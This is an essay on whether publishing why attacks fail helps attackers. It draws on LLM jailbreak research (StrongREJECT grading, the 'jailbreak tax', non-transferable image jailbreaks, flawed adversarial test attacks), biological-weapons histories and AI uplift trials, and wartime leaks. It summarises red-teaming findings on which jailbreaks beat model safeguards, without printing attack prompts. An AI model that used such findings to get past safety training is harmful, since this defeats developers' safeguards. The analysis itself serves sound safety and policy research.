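Some AI companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A failed software exploit is often easy to notice, as when the BlueKeep exploit crashed its targets, but a failed jailbreak can look like a success. The model's answer may be fluent and confident but vague, irrelevant or wrong, and the people who most need its help with a dangerous task are the least able to tell.

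A published explanation can tell attackers something they might not learn from their own attempts. Someone who got a useless answer from a jailbroken model may keep trusting it until a researcher explains that such answers tend to be bad.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which an attack works. Many have counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a stock refusal phrase. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this greatly exaggerates what attackers get. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried the same attack, the answers were generally empty or incoherent.

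Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic grader. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could publish a model's answers without creating an information hazard. The grader is itself a language model. It decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The score is

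(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

To check the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models. Compared with the human ratings, counting refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Attacks that ranked higher by phrase count also tended to rank lower in the human ratings, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings.

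Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models. Most did much worse than originally reported, and only a few were highly effective. But an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would still have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on every model.

Researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, they gave requests altered by jailbreaks to a model without refusal training, which would have answered the original requests anyway. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most.

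A study that finds most attacks weak also shows readers which ones are strong. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it may save attackers some effort. But developers read the same results, and a company that runs its own model can retrain it once for all its users. Two versions of one attack worked well on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the two newer models, and Souly and colleagues suspect the developers had trained the newer ones to resist it.

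Newer evaluations support the main finding. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automatic graders with human ratings of 730 answers in two collections. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human raters on 89.5% and 93.0% of answers. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. Its developers had compiled one of the collections, which may have favoured it, but it also did best on the other. On the harder collection, which left out refusals, about a third of the answers that another commonly used grader marked as successful were failures according to the human raters.

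The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small models. One family of attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by the phrase count but in only 4 of 150 by StrongREJECT's criteria. They read the answers from one model and found that 31 of 50 only restated the request. They had not checked their version of the StrongREJECT grader against human raters, so the 4 may be somewhat off, but no plausible error would bring it near 144.

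Nguyen and colleagues also found that the results depend on how many tries an attack gets. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. In one comparison, an attack led another by 64% to 32%. After they changed the number and arrangement of the tries, the first attack trailed by 16% to 66%. A report that a jailbreak "does not work" may therefore mean only that it did not work within the effort the researchers allowed.

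### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT's grader can judge whether an answer sounds convincing, but a convincing answer may be false. Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes an expert, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mainly in school mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

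Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, already had its own safety training, so the researchers reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, which made it refuse most of them. To check that the odd wording alone would not explain any loss of accuracy, they replaced the bombs with unicorns and confirmed that the model could still solve the problems.

They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

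tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the model has lost a quarter of its normal accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. The most damaging reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while some had almost no effect on accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks overcame more than 99% of refusals but lowered accuracy by up to 26%. How often an attack overcame refusals was a poor guide to how much it reduced accuracy. When the researchers simply cancelled the instruction to refuse, the model answered as well as before, so the attacks caused the loss of accuracy, not the safety measures.

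The attack with the largest jailbreak tax was one of the two that Souly and colleagues had found most effective. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain part of the difference. But a grader that gives high scores to specific, convincing answers probably also gives them to confident mistakes, which an attacker without expert knowledge would also have trouble spotting.

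Defenders benefit when jailbreaks make models less accurate, but some models lose much less accuracy than others. Nikolić and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found no sign that the loss shrank with model size. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did find a clear decline among newer models. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The real losses are probably a little larger, because the tests were multiple-choice and a model that understood nothing would still guess some answers correctly.

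Most of the 28 attacks disguise the question, which better models can decipher but weaker models often cannot. The attacks still reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of plain recall, and in a preliminary trial on a longer task the average loss was 40%. However, the strongest attack in the study lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and it got at least 92% of a small set of harmful requests past Anthropic's filters.

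Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbroken models being less capable. Their evidence comes from one company's models, and most of the 28 attacks no longer get past the company's filters. Even so, the advice seems right, because a developer who relied on this loss of capability would have to measure it again for every new model and every new attack.

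Developers repaired these attacks by accident when they built models that are better at making sense of garbled requests, whereas in the other cases somebody repaired an attack by changing it. Attackers could do little with the published explanation except pick a different attack or wait for a better model. The greater danger was that defenders might mistake a temporary weakness for lasting protection. Developers could revise their risk estimates without the full text of the jailbreaks, which Zhu and colleagues withheld.

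### Image jailbreaks that did not carry over

Many models accept pictures as well as text, and researchers can alter a picture so that it makes a model answer forbidden requests. Making such a picture usually requires access to the model's inner workings, which companies often keep secret. An attacker could instead make the picture using a freely available model and hope that it also works on a company's model. Earlier researchers had done this with text.

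In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images built to jailbreak some models also worked on others, using more than 40 openly available models. The images always worked on the models they were built for, even when built for eight at once, but almost never on any other. The exceptions were nearly identical models, such as the same model after a little more training. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they did not claim transferable image jailbreaks were impossible. They had lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and listed better attacks, detection and more robust models as promising subjects for research.

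They conjectured that a search may easily find a picture that works on only one model because it has so many pictures to choose from. A short text of the kind used in earlier attacks has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while the number of possible versions of the pictures they used has nearly two million digits. They also suspected that the way a model passes visual information to its language component matters.

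Withholding the result would have hidden little. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), another group, led by Javier Rando, independently reported the same failure in 2024. Schaeffer also proposed the central idea of this later paper, which explains the failure differently from the conjecture about the number of possible pictures. Its explanation is that a text attack changes an input that all models process in much the same way, whereas each model converts a picture into its own internal numbers, so an attack tuned to one model's numbers has little effect on another.

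Gupta and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input but arrange their internal numbers differently, like two maps of a city with different grids. An attack on the input harms both equally. Now suppose an attack changes the internal numbers instead, and the second model's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's. With H internal numbers, the harm that carries over averages zero, and its typical size as a fraction of the original harm is about

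√(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096 this is about 1.2%. The proof covers an idealised case, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models may differ by more than a rotation. In their experiments, attacks on internal numbers did carry over between models whose internals matched closely, which is consistent with the general idea.

This gives defenders a reason to compare their models' internals with those of openly available models. But Gupta and colleagues mention research suggesting that models' internals become more alike as the models grow. If that is right, the protection could weaken even if nobody improves the attacks, much as the jailbreak tax has shrunk.

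Since then, *FORCE* (2025) and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) have reported image jailbreaks that carry over between models. It is hard to show that the 2024 explanation helped. *FORCE* cites Schaeffer and colleagues but says that research on classification tasks inspired its analysis. Cui and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to attacks that overfit, or fit one model too closely, which resembles the 2024 conjecture. But overfitting is one of the first explanations a machine learning researcher would suspect, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they got the idea from Schaeffer and colleagues.

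The negative result may have mattered more for encouraging further research than for explaining why the attack failed. A large, capable team had failed at something that works with text and had said the question was open, which makes it an attractive project for other academics. Defenders could take up the same question. They also learned that every open model in the study was easy to jailbreak directly, which is a more urgent problem for anyone who runs one.

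### Faults in the test attack

Research on image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, provides a better argument for publishing why attacks fail. People can fool these programs with small, deliberate changes to a picture. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences and typically test them by attacking them. When an attack fails, they can't tell from the result alone whether the defence is strong or they built the attack badly.

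*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, an effect that made the usual attacks fail without making the classifiers much harder to fool. Attacks designed with this effect in mind got around it.

Other researchers then wrote guidelines for testing, but 13 later defences turned out to have the same kind of problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues therefore tried to automate the checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). They list six faults that can make a test attack fail, with a warning sign and a remedy for each. Some of the faults are mundane. Four widely used software libraries contained a version of a standard attack that returned its last attempt even if an earlier one had succeeded, so testers missed the success. In another case, the testers had stopped their attack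 too early, and running it longer reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 48% to zero.

Pintor and colleagues retested seven defences whose original tests had reported accuracy under attack of between 32% and 95%. After they corrected the faults in those tests, no defence kept more than 9% accuracy, and one fell from 95% to 1%. They had picked most of the seven because earlier work had already shown the tests to be wrong, so these results show that their checks for faulty tests catch known mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are. The checks raised no warnings for two sound tests but did for the tests of six other published defences, which means that those six tests were unreliable, not that the defences were necessarily weak. The absence of a warning doesn't prove a defence strong either, since a better attack may still exist.

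Testers need this help more than attackers do, partly because a researcher who has invented a defence hopes the attack will fail and has little reason to look further when it does, while an attacker keeps trying. Publishing the faults corrects this bias, which mainly affects defenders. A mistake in a researcher's test attack also protects nobody from an attacker who builds a better one, unlike a mistake in ransomware, which protects victims until the gang notices it.

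Attackers can also use the catalogue to find out why an attack is failing and what to change. Pintor and colleagues do not discuss this in the body of their paper. The concern is most serious when attackers use the same faulty tools as the testers, because correcting a shared library then improves the attacks of everyone who downloads it. Metasploit's repair of the BlueKeep exploit had the same drawback.

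The argument for publishing is that a defence nobody has tested properly will fail once people depend on it, when it is harder to replace. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), named for the attacker's advantage of seeing the defence first, reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, get past defences for language models too. If researchers did not publish the faults in their test attacks, companies would keep choosing defences by how well they withstood faulty attacks, and would have no good way to tell which defences were sound.

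I find the reply convincing for faults in testing methods, less so for a flaw in one particular defence that people already use.

A tester who discovers such a flaw can report it privately to the owner, under the company's reporting rules, and still publish the general fault in the testing method. This works well when a company runs its own model and can change the filters for everyone at once, but much less well for an openly released model, because people who have downloaded copies may never install a better defence.

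## Biological weapons: histories of failure and null results on AI assistance

A company that runs an AI model can change its filters within days of learning about an attack, but a new vaccine or drug usually takes years. A mistake about what to publish on biological weapons is therefore harder to correct. There is also less experience to learn from, because historians know of only a handful of terrorist groups that seriously tried to make biological weapons, and most of those failed. Ransomware gangs, by comparison, attack thousands of victims.

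Anyone who studies these failures has to decide how much to say about their causes. Researchers whose uplift studies find that an AI model gave people very little help now face the same decision.

### The inquiry into Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, made several attacks with biological agents in the early 1990s, all of which failed. The sect also made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Those two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

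Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that spent several years investigating the sect's weapons work. The team interviewed former leaders and exchanged letters with them. Its report drew on three years of interviews with imprisoned members (Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, published the report as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) added new material in a second edition.

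The team did not interview Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, so its account of what went wrong there comes largely from his colleagues, who may have been glad to blame him. Japan executed Endo in 2018, along with Asahara and eleven of his other followers, so he can no longer be interviewed.

Danzig and his colleagues concluded that terrorists would find chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones. At the report's launch, Danzig said that biology takes a "hands-on feel" that comes from laboratory work. A reader could treat this comparison as advice about which weapon to choose, but the subway attack had already made it widely known.

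Much of what they learned was about how the sect was run. Asahara's senior followers exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. Because they worked in secret, they could not ask outsiders for a second opinion when something failed. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax" in pursuing the sect, yet even their occasional attention frightened it into shelving its weapons work several times. Danzig found it striking that the sect kept returning to that work. He compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

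A terrorist would have trouble acting on these diagnoses. A sect could in principle reward honest reports of failure, but that is hard for people who believe their leader is infallible. It could seek outside advice only by telling more people what it was doing. Police, however, can use the lesson about disruption immediately, without any knowledge of biology.

In the preface, Danzig and his colleagues say they blurred or withheld some details to avoid helping terrorists. This was sensible, since most of their advice to officials does not depend on laboratory detail. The omissions make it harder for other specialists to check the technical parts of the account, which is a real loss when the central witness is missing. But a government could ask the team for the details privately.

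Nobody seems to have traced a later weapons attempt to the report. That is weak reassurance, because very few groups are trying to build such weapons, and one that learned from the report would be unlikely to say so.

### Skill that documents do not carry

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a more general reason to think that such histories are fairly safe to publish. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she compares state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States, with Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that hands-on skill and good organisation mattered more than documents or equipment. Much of what an experienced laboratory worker knows is tacit, meaning that the worker has never written it down and perhaps could not. People pass such knowledge on by working side by side. One Soviet plant received detailed written instructions from another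 and still needed specialists to come and teach its staff.

If she is right, a written diagnosis does little for an unskilled group, because no document contains what the group lacks. The argument is weaker for readers who already have the skill. A trained team with one remaining problem might gain a great deal from a single sentence about it that a beginner would not know how to use. Lewis and colleagues similarly distinguish between a hostile state, for which a piece of biological information may be dangerous, and a would-be bioterrorist, for whom it may be useless. Her thesis therefore supports publishing the general finding that skill matters, but not technical corrections.

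Not every attack needs an organisation. The FBI concluded that a single government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The case fits the claim about skill, since the FBI's suspect had worked with the agent for years, but it fits the claim about organisation poorly. A trained person with access to a good laboratory may already have what a large sect tried for years to assemble without success.

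Lewis and colleagues say tacit knowledge is one of the things that may protect the public, because scientific papers seldom convey it, but they warn that this protection may not last as science becomes easier to do and to read about. An AI model that answers a beginner's questions at the bench might supply some of what a teacher would. The laboratory trials of 2025 and 2026 tested whether it does.

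### What the Zawahiri memo blames

A captured al-Qaeda message suggests that publicity can do harm even when it explains nothing. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that reportedly came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message dated 15 April 1999 to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure and later al-Qaeda's leader.

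Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. Cohen had appeared on television in November 1997 with a bag of sugar to show how little material a devastating attack would take.

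Zawahiri's message is better evidence than a public boast because he was writing privately to a colleague. But he was also arguing for a new project, and their enemies' fear of it was a good argument in its favour. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 subway attack. Pita and Gunaratna also report that al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s. The warnings therefore probably did not create the ambition, but they may well have influenced which weapon al-Qaeda tried and when, because it started its programme in May 1999, a month after the message.

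The warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons but did not correct a failed method. Their claim that such weapons were simple to make also proved false for al-Qaeda, which set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for the work. That claim therefore falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. If the warnings misled al-Qaeda about the difficulty, they harmed the public by attracting the group to these weapons, but perhaps also helped by leading it to underestimate the work.

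Zawahiri recognised that his group lacked a specialist, and in the same message he called finding one "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. Al-Qaeda spent the next two years looking for one, dismissed its first recruit as a disappointment, and had to abandon its laboratory when the invasion began. Pita and Gunaratna see the failed attempts to recruit scientists as typical of the whole programme. Al-Qaeda therefore gained little from reaching much of Ouagrham-Gormley's diagnosis fifteen years before her book appeared.

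One argument for publishing histories of failure is that they counter the claim that biological weapons are easy to make. If officials keep repeating that claim and historians don't write about the groups that struggled, terrorists hear only encouragement. An honest account of Aum Shinrikyo's wasted years might deter some readers, but not all, since Aum itself carried on after repeated failures.

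### Deciding who gains

Lewis and colleagues offer a framework for deciding what to disclose. They argue that the same disclosure can help some people and hinder others, so the options should not be treated as points on a single scale from openness to secrecy. They recommend that scientists try to predict the hazard before starting the work, consider how much the result would help both good and bad actors, and then choose the form of disclosure that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

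To judge how hazardous a finding is, they ask what it adds to widely available knowledge and whether it could substitute for something else the attacker lacks, such as money, staff or time. They advise caution when the risk is uncertain, because underestimating a catastrophic risk does far more harm than overestimating it. They point out that information that clarifies the size of a risk is therefore very valuable.

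Lewis and colleagues, like Bostrom, warn that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to what they are meant to hide. They also suggest that although "security by obscurity" is unreliable, its opposite may be even worse.

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. This caution backfired because it limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

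Withholding the sequence prolonged the mistaken belief that the toxin had no treatment, both among the public and among anyone who wanted to use it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm in this case, partly because even the worst plausible outcome was an act of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They would set a higher bar for disclosing a finding that might lead to an uncontrollable epidemic.

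The same reasoning supports publicly debunking a biological threat by showing that a defence works. It gives much less support for explaining how the threat fell short. People can act on the news that an antitoxin works without learning anything about how to make a more harmful toxin.

### Early uplift studies

By 2023 AI developers and governments wanted to know whether language models would help people make biological weapons, but almost no experiments had tested this. RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three people each planned a fictional attack based on one of four scenarios, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two language models. Experts graded how workable the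 plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the teams with AI and those without.

RAND referred to the models only as A and B. This kept readers from learning which one to prefer but also made the result harder to apply to a specific product.

The study used models that are now several generations old, and its comparison of four teams with eight could detect only a very large effect. It also tested planning, which Ouagrham-Gormley argues was never the main difficulty, so a team with an excellent plan might still have been unable to carry out any of it.

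### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger experiment in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus.

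The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favorable measure after seeing the results. Their main measure was the share of people who completed all the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group.

Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. By a standard approximation, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four. The result on this measure is therefore only weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

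Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group doing better in 16 of 17 more detailed comparisons. The chance of getting 16 or more heads in 17 coin tosses is about 1 in 7,300, but the evidence here is much weaker than that. The comparisons are not independent, because a person who does well at one task is likely to do well at the next. The results still point towards a modest benefit that the main measure was too blunt to show.

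The trial is much better evidence that the work is hard for beginners. About 94% of the participants did not finish, although they had an equipped laboratory, eight weeks and, unlike Aum Shinrikyo's members, no need to hide from the police. Yet nine beginners did finish, five of them with only the internet, which is worrying for anyone who expected none to.

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a personal account by one of the trial's researchers from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Someone who had seen only that score might have expected the AI group in the trial to do far better than it did.

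### A study that found more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the Active Site paper, reported a much larger effect. Beginners who could use language models did significantly better on computer-based biology problems than beginners with only the internet, and better than experts. The models' existing safeguards did not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI has substantially lowered the barrier to expert-level biological knowledge.

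*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two papers as the most rigorous experimental tests of the risk so far. Their findings are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the hands-on work successfully. Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted this large gain in knowledge and small gain in practice.

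But it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on that explanation, because the studies also differed in their models, their tasks and what counted as success. For example, someone who answers 60% of questions correctly instead of 30% has doubled their score, while someone who completes most of a long laboratory process instead of half of it still counts as a failure on Active Site's main measure.

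Critics of the Active Site trial made a different objection, that beginners were the wrong people to study. They argued that AI will help trained biologists first, because they can recognise good advice and carry it out, and that a few capable people with bad intentions are more dangerous than many incapable ones. Trained biologists are also more likely than beginners to fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which supports the critics. However, beginners are far more numerous than experts, and their gains are easier to measure because they start from close to nothing. The researchers did not treat the trial as evidence about trained biologists, and it would be a mistake for a government to do so.

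### How people used the null result

The trial did inform people who think about policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. That does not show that the estimates became more accurate, and some of the narrowing may have come from seeing the other forecasts, since people's estimates tend to converge when they see what others think.

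The forecasters also said what a different result would have meant to them. If a future version of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high. A simple model shows how that might be reasonable. Suppose a fraction f of the risk comes from people held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, and that this part grows in proportion to their success. Then

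(1 − f) + 5f = 2,

which gives f = 0.25. The forecasters were answering roughly as if a quarter of the danger came from such people. They may have reasoned quite differently, since a fivefold effect would also tell them something about how capable the models had become. But the answer shows why regulators want the size of the effect and its uncertainty, and why "no significant difference" is not enough for them.

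### What to leave out of a null result

The bare result of an uplift study, such as "four of 77 against five of 76", gives an attacker almost nothing because it contains no laboratory knowledge. At most, it may discourage a beginner who had hoped a chatbot would do the hard part.

Regulators will soon want to know something about why beginners failed, because they need to judge whether next year's model will change the result. A better model could remove the obstacle within months if the AI gave wrong advice, but better advice may make little difference for years if the advice was already right and the beginners were clumsy. These explanations call for different policies, so regulators can't choose a policy from the result alone.

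A full account of why participants in a trial failed could be more dangerous than a history of Aum Shinrikyo. The sect's members were often unsure what had gone wrong, and their secrecy kept them from asking anyone who might have known. In a trial, experienced scientists design the tasks and can see what each participant does. Some participants also succeed, so a reader could compare the successes with the failures. A complete record of obstacles and remedies would come close to a troubleshooting guide, the kind of written help that a beginner without a teacher lacks.

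Researchers can give regulators much of what they need without such a record. They can report how large the effect was and how uncertain the estimate is, and say in general terms whether knowledge or practice was the greater difficulty. They can give the details privately to governments and the companies that make the models. Coordinated disclosure can work here, unlike with ransomware, because an AI company can use a private account of what its model helped with to decide what the model should refuse.

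As the toxin case showed, outsiders cannot check findings that are shared only in private. Registering a trial in advance helps a little, because outsiders can confirm that the researchers reported the measure they promised, even if the detailed records stay closed. It also makes withholding the result awkward, since everyone knows it exists.

People who write about counterterrorism disagree about how far to take such restraint. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues that writers could be much more disciplined about publishing material useful to terrorists, and that critics resist this partly because they wrongly assume it requires harsh limits on speech. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel object to the rule that governments should withhold anything that might help a terrorist. They think it has led governments to keep too much private, and they identify conditions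 under which sharing information improves counterterrorism even when terrorists could use it.

Both views can apply to uplift studies. Self-restraint makes sense for the laboratory records, which few people outside the field need. Shapiro and Siegel's warning applies to the results, which an official might be tempted to restrict merely because the subject is biological weapons. Without those results, the public debate would rest on written tests, which would have suggested that AI gave beginners far more practical help than it did in 2025.

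A null result about AI becomes less informative with each new model, so Hong and colleagues were sensible to put "Mid-2025" in their title. A description of a practical obstacle, by contrast, can become more dangerous over time because, as Lewis and colleagues warn, the techniques needed to exploit it may get cheaper, and nobody can withdraw the description by then.

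## War and nuclear secrecy: governments that declined to comment

A published account of a biological obstacle may help somebody years later, but in a war the enemy is already attacking and may act on such an explanation within days. Governments therefore tend not to say why an enemy's weapons are failing. Military writers often cite two cases in which somebody revealed the reason.

### Congressman May and the depth charges

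In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, held a press conference after touring American bases in the Pacific. To reassure families who were frightened for their sons in the submarine service, he said that the submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges (bombs that sink and explode underwater) to go off at too shallow a depth. News agencies sent the story out that day, and newspapers including one in Honolulu printed it, according to *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* (2026).

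Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, commander of the Pacific submarine fleet, wrote bitterly to another admiral that Congressman May would be pleased to know the Japanese now set their depth charges deeper. After the war he blamed May's remark for the loss of "ten submarines and 800 officers and men". Clay Blair, a historian and former submariner, recorded this estimate in his 1975 book *Silent Victory*.

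May's remark could have done great harm. The US Navy's postwar study *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons* found that Japanese crews were quick to believe they had sunk a submarine and leave. Like a ransomware gang that trusts its own encryption, they had little reason to look for a fault until somebody told them there was one. The fault was also easy to fix, since a crew with the right equipment only had to set its depth charges deeper.

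Evidence that Japan used the remark is much harder to find. *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* states that Japan received the information, but cites no Japanese order, message or witness, and acknowledges that no document connects the press conference to the loss of any submarine. It also describes a postwar assessment by the Pacific submarine fleet, which found that Japanese depth-charge settings got deeper after 1943. The assessment did not attribute this change to Congressman May's remark, and found that Japan never learned how deep American submarines could go.

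The only evidence left is the order of events, which is the weakest of the usual kinds of evidence for a cause, and here it doesn't fit very well. Japan adopted a new depth charge in 1942, the year before May spoke. *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons* gives its deepest setting as 480 feet, compared with 197 feet for the original version of the older type. So someone in the Japanese navy had already seen a use for deeper explosions. The study also found that crews kept setting their charges too shallow, especially in the first two years of the war. Counted from the US entry into the war, those years ended in December 1943, about six months after the press conference.

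Lockwood's estimate that the Japanese had changed their settings to about 250 feet raises another doubt, because apparently neither type of charge could be set to anything between 197 and 292 feet. He may have meant the depth at which the charges seemed to explode, which could have differed from the setting, since British tests of similar mechanisms found errors of up to 60 feet. Either way, he was probably relying on what American crews heard and felt, from which he could tell that the attacks had changed but not why.

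May's total of ten submarines is also hard to check, because he does not seem to have named them. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war, about 36 of them after he spoke. Some of those losses had nothing to do with depth settings. *Tang* and *Tullibee* sank when their own torpedoes circled back, and an American ship probably sank *Seawolf*. More submarines were also on patrol later in the war, so losses could have risen even if Japanese attacks had become no more accurate.

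The best-known loss of the following months, USS *Wahoo* in October 1943, is a poor example of the harm attributed to May. A Japanese aircraft caught the submarine on the surface, and ships then followed its leaking oil and dropped as many as 50 depth charges. The wreck lies at 213 feet, so a charge with the old setting of 197 feet could have exploded very close to the submarine.

Lockwood may still have been partly right. A Japanese officer could have read the story and pressed captains to start using the deeper settings they already had sooner than they otherwise would have. But that possibility is not a good basis for estimating that ten submarines were lost as a result.

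May could also have reassured the families without saying why the crews were surviving. News of their survival alone might have made a careful Japanese officer doubt the reported sinkings, but he could have dismissed it as propaganda. Publishing the reason was worse because any escort captain could easily test it on his next attack.

### The Falklands bombs

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. British troops began landing on 21 May. Argentine pilots flew so low to avoid British missiles that many of their bombs didn't have time to arm before hitting ships, and failed to explode.

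British news organisations reported that Argentine bombs were failing. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, later accused the BBC World Service of giving the Argentines information that led them to correct the fault. He thought the broadcasters cared more about their reputation for truth than about the lives of British servicemen. But the BBC had reportedly learned of the failures from a Ministry of Defence briefing. If so, the ministry made the first mistake, and one of its own censors might have approved the story.

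The House of Commons Defence Committee held an inquiry into how the government had handled information during the war. The Hull History Centre's archive entry *Select Committee on Defence* records that the BBC and ITV both submitted evidence. The committee's December 1982 report criticised the Ministry of Defence's preparations for dealing with the press, but accepted that a government may have good military reasons to withhold information. The ministry also asked a group under General Sir Hugh Beach to study whether Britain should censor reporting in a future war. Neither inquiry seems to have established that a broadcast caused Argentina to change its bombs.

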